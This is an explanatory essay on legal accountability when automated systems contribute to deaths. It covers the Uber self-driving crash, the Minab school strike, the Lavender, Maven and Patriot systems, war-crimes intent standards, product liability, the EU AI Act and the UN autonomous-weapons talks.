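Vasquez was supposed to make up for the software's limits, but she had a television programme streaming on her phone. The investigators found she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her defence said she had only been listening to the programme.

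In 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

This was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because the software had not learned on its own to ignore people outside crossings. By Simpson and Müller's test, Uber also had to guard against this failure, since people cross city streets away from crossings far more often than a once-in-300-years rainstorm occurs. Herzberg had also never agreed to take part in Uber's road test.

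Uber could argue that it had guarded against the failure by putting a driver in the car, but that relied on the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Hawley considered unrealistic for Patriot crews. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Vasquez deserved some of the blame. The moral crumple zone is still a fair description of the outcome, because other people had designed the software and decided that one driver was enough, but only she was convicted.

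## What the law can reach when a system performed as specified

Someone can deserve blame for a harm without having committed a crime or legally owing the victim money. Prosecutors must prove every element of a defined offence, and people who sue must show that the law gives them a claim against the defendant. Both are harder when the software met its specification, because usually nobody meant to hurt the victim and no part of the system had failed.

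### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they are bound by many of the same rules as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required. Four of the rules matter most here:

- Distinction: armies may attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
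- Presumption of civilian status: in case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian, and must treat a school or house as a civilian building.
- Precautions: those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must take constant care to spare civilians.
- Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

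None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. If software is right about 90% of the people it flags, the treaty does not specify whether the other 10% creates enough doubt that the army must presume each flagged person is a civilian.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, argues that planners must at least use reasonably current data, especially for a fixed building whose change of use was visible in public satellite images.

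Proportionality gives little protection when the record is wrong, because an officer who believes a school is an empty military building expects few civilian deaths. It matters more for Lavender, since commanders reportedly knew families would be in the houses they bombed. A court would have to ask whether 15 or 20 civilian deaths were excessive for one junior militant, and the answer would be the same even if the program were perfectly accurate.

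The defending side has duties too. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* says Iran should not have put a school next to a military compound. But even if the defender breaches its duties, the attacker must still check what it is attacking. These rules protect civilians, not an army's own pilots, so they do not cover the Patriot shootdowns.

### Why a breach may not be a crime

A state breaches the duty of precaution if its forces failed to do what was feasible, and nobody has to prove what any one person knew. A criminal court can convict a defendant only if the defendant had a guilty state of mind and an offence covers what the defendant did.

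International criminal law has no separate offence of failing to take precautions. Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the International Criminal Court's detailed definitions of war crimes, says in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, deliberately left precautions out because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishment. He compares this with taking musical instruments away from prisoners of war, which violates the Geneva Conventions but doesn't appear to have been made a war crime.

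The number of deaths does not determine whether an attack was a crime either. Corn (2024) notes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in carrying out attacks are almost always defined by the attacker's conduct. A deliberate attack on a school can therefore be a crime even if few people die, and a strike that kills many children may not be one.

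### Where lawyers disagree about Minab

Several lawyers analysed the Minab strike from early press reports, including Rona, Just Security, Marta Bo (*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Asser Institute, 2026) and Louis Perez (*AI, international law, and the Minab test*, JusticeInfo). Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch also examined the case (*Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, 2026). All five found that the strike probably breached the duty to take precautions, but they differed on other questions.

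| | Did the strike breach distinction? | Could it be a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | On its face, yes, though the US accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith | Unlikely without evidence of intent |
| Rona | Doubtful if the mistake was in good faith | Unclear under international law, but yes under US law |
| Bo | The school was the direct object of the attack | Yes, because such serious failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness |
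| Kumar | The attack may have been indiscriminate | Yes, if those responsible were reckless enough |
| Perez | Attacking a school is a clear violation, but the main breach concerns precautions | No, because negligence is not enough |

The disagreement over the rule of distinction is about whether it depends on what the building was or on what the attacker believed it was. If it depends on the building, the United States broke the rule as soon as it aimed at a school. If it depends on belief, an honest and reasonable mistake complies with the rule, and the question is whether anyone could reasonably have believed such an outdated record.

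### Intent, recklessness and mistake

Suppose an officer orders an attack on a school that a database lists as a barracks. Criminal lawyers would distinguish several possible states of mind:

- Intent: the officer knows it is a school and means to hit it.
- Knowledge: the officer wants to hit something else, but is practically certain that the attack will also destroy the school.
- Recklessness: the officer realises there is a serious risk that the record is wrong, and attacks anyway without a good reason.
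- Negligence: the officer never considers the risk, although a careful officer would have.

The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence of an act, knowing that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events" is enough. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind, so even a careless mistake can be a defence to a crime that requires intent. If recklessness is enough for the crime, the mistake does not help an officer who consciously took the risk.

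Other authorities accept recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, gave the example of a person who shells a town without meaning to kill civilians but takes a "high and unjustifiable risk" of doing so. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) notes that recklessness has been considered an appropriate standard for cases like Minab.

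The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. After American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military's investigation found that some personnel had not complied with the rules of engagement and the law of war. It concluded that these failures were not war crimes because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar points out that this narrower reading would not protect anyone before an international court.

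### Whether accepting an error rate is enough

Suppose a commander orders attacks on 50 people, and the software that identified them is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 identifications are correct is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

The commander can be 99.5% sure that at least one of the 50 people targeted will be attacked by mistake, even though each one is probably a militant. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would be attacked in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that the crime requires intent to make a civilian the object of the attack, and that the commander intended to attack only militants. No international court appears to have decided this question for targeting software.

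The law allows some attacks that are certain to kill bystanders, so knowing that civilians will die does not always make a commander guilty. But a person who is misidentified and attacked is the target, so the commander cannot count that death as incidental harm from an attack on someone else.

Recklessness fits a known error rate better. A court could then ask whether the risk was justified, which would depend largely on whether the army could have checked. An army that drops a feasible check to get more targets has a much weaker defence than a unit that must act within minutes. Perez thinks that as errors become more frequent, deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply "a form of indirect intent", but presents this as a way the law might develop.

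### Whether failing to check a record is enough

Failing to check can be evidence of guilt even though it is not itself a crime. Bo argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious, and their result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, which is closer to Bo's view than to Perez's.

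Bo's inference is strong only if the people involved saw the problem. An officer who dismisses a warning that nobody has verified a target for seven years may be reckless, but one who sees a recent review date, and doesn't know that the reviewer merely confirmed the old entry, may have made an honest mistake. Just Security doubted that a prosecution would succeed, partly because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

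Later reports that staff ignored alerts about old intelligence strengthen the case for recklessness, but they do not prove it. An alert could show staff that a record was old without showing that the building was a school. If the system raised such alerts for hundreds of targets, the risk at any one of them may have looked small.

Bo adds that planners can choose which data a targeting system uses and can set it to flag old information. Failing to take these steps can itself breach the duty of precaution, so the duty begins when staff configure the software, before anyone approves a target.

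American law may reach further. The US War Crimes Act incorporates parts of a 1907 Hague convention, including a duty to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that this makes failing to take precautions a war crime. Schools are not on the list, so a court would have to treat a primary school as such a building for the argument to work. Just Security reads the Act more narrowly and notes that it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

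According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, and prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a specific individual, which may be difficult when several reviewers and two agencies handled the record.

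### Command responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a stricter test, under which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute applies that test to civilian superiors.

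The lower standard for military commanders is of limited help because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime. Software cannot meet the requirement either, because it is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. A commander who personally orders attacks with reckless disregard for civilians can still be directly guilty where the law accepts recklessness.

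Rona thinks the people who set policy may be more exposed to liability than those who carried out the strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's public contempt for "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence if investigators linked it to changes that caused the strike. Someone lower in the chain of command would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful, or if the orders were manifestly unlawful.

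A court must also have jurisdiction. The ICC cannot try Americans for Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Palestine has joined, so the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza, though Israel disputes this claim. The court's arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant include the crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Other countries' courts could try Americans who travel there, if their laws allow it. A future US administration could also bring charges, since American law sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes that result in death, because they can carry the death penalty.

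### State responsibility

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no one is guilty of a crime. It owes full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate credible allegations of war crimes. The use of software does not change this. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a UN group of experts confirmed in 2022 that states remain responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons.

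This form of responsibility suits harms with many small causes, but it is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and individual victims cannot sue there.

Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families US$61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility. Kumar notes that such payments do not aim to meet the international standard for reparation.

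### Suing the company that made the system

People harmed by a product can usually sue its maker without proving that the maker meant any harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect means that the particular item departed from its intended design.
- A design defect means that the whole product line was unreasonably dangerous.
- A warning defect means that the maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

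A program that met its specification has no manufacturing defect, so the claimant must normally challenge the specification. In many US states, a design-defect claim requires evidence of a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Such evidence would be fairly easy to provide for the hospital score, because researchers trained a model on illness instead of cost and it selected sicker patients. It would be harder to provide for a face search, since every system sometimes matches images of different people and the police choose the match threshold.

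The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. Suppose a bad score keeps 1,000 patients out of a care programme, and 100 of them have a medical crisis, when only 80 would have had one with the programme. The score caused 20 crises, but nobody can tell which. For each of the 100 patients, the chance that the programme would have prevented the crisis is 20%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 100 could lose unless the court compensates people for a lost chance of a better outcome, as some do in medical cases.

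American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product. Even if they treated Maven as one, US evidence rules would generally bar claimants from using its later ability to flag inconsistent intelligence to prove that the earlier design was defective. Claimants could use it to show that a better design was feasible if the maker denied that.

### Immunity for governments and contractors

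Military suppliers have a further defence, from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because, his family alleged, the escape hatch opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
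2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

Meeting the specification is part of the defence. A software supplier could still lose if the government had approved only general goals, or if the supplier had hidden a known weakness.

People can sue the US government for negligence, but not over wartime combat, injuries suffered in foreign countries or officials' policy choices. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that built the Vincennes's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims in *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. American service members also cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service, a rule that barred any negligence claim against it over the F/A-18 pilot's death in 2003.

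Claims against civilian agencies can succeed when a law directly governs their decisions. Australian welfare recipients got their money back because income averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, without having to prove that the software was defective. Robert Williams likewise sued over how Detroit police used a facial recognition match, not over the program's design.

### The European Union's new liability rules

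The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim just by showing that the software did what the developer specified.

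The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

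But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of certain property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination alone. A patient injured by faulty medical software could have a claim, while a person with a false welfare debt would not, unless the debt also caused a recognised illness.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because no agreement was in sight. Claims against a welfare office or hospital for using a system carelessly therefore still depend on each country's own law.

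### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, be aware of automation bias and override the output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate. The rule does not require the two people to use independent evidence.

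These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because courts can presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements. For almost a year, and longer for AI in regulated products, claimants using the new liability rules will be unable to rely on most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

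Authorities can fine companies that break the EU AI Act, but the Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven in those uses. The EU left such systems mainly to international law.

### Whether the UN weapons talks cover decision support

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

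Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description. Lavender and Maven do not, as their users describe them, because a person approves each attack. The description does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening, so states could disagree about whether an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has intervened.

The boundary is less clear when software passes information to other machines. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that an earlier draft covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the agreed text requires only that components operate together. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari thinks the new wording could include sensors and analysis software that might contribute to an autonomous attack. A program that scores people could then fall within the description if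 its list goes to a drone instead of an officer. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might have to review the legality of such software before using it.

The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, called the description workable and urged states not to narrow it.

### The November 2026 conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva begin negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

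Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at around two in the morning on the final night of the UN talks, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord.

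The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. It is reasonable to argue that existing law suffices, at least for decision-support systems. The duties to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to verify targets and to weigh civilian harm apply whatever technology an army uses. An army that followed them would not bomb a school because of an old database entry. A treaty that covered only weapons operating without human intervention would probably not have applied to Minab or to the strikes the Israeli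 officers described.

Supporters of new rules reply that states wrote the existing law for decisions made by people. The phrase "everything feasible" gives little guidance on how accurate a targeting program must be, how old its data may be or how long a reviewer must spend on each target. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on how armies use other autonomous weapons. Binding limits would give commanders more definite rules than a general duty of care does, although compliance would be difficult to monitor.

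For systems like Lavender and Maven, the larger weakness is enforcement. Investigators need records of what the software recommended, what data it used and what the reviewer checked, and armies usually keep these secret. Bo suggests logging decisions better. Perez raises the possibility of punishing military personnel whose negligence kills civilians, which would make such breaches of the duty of precaution a crime. The threat of punishment might also make staff more reluctant to report mistakes. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), the UN has added a separate forum on military uses of AI, so states could discuss such measures outside the weapons talks.
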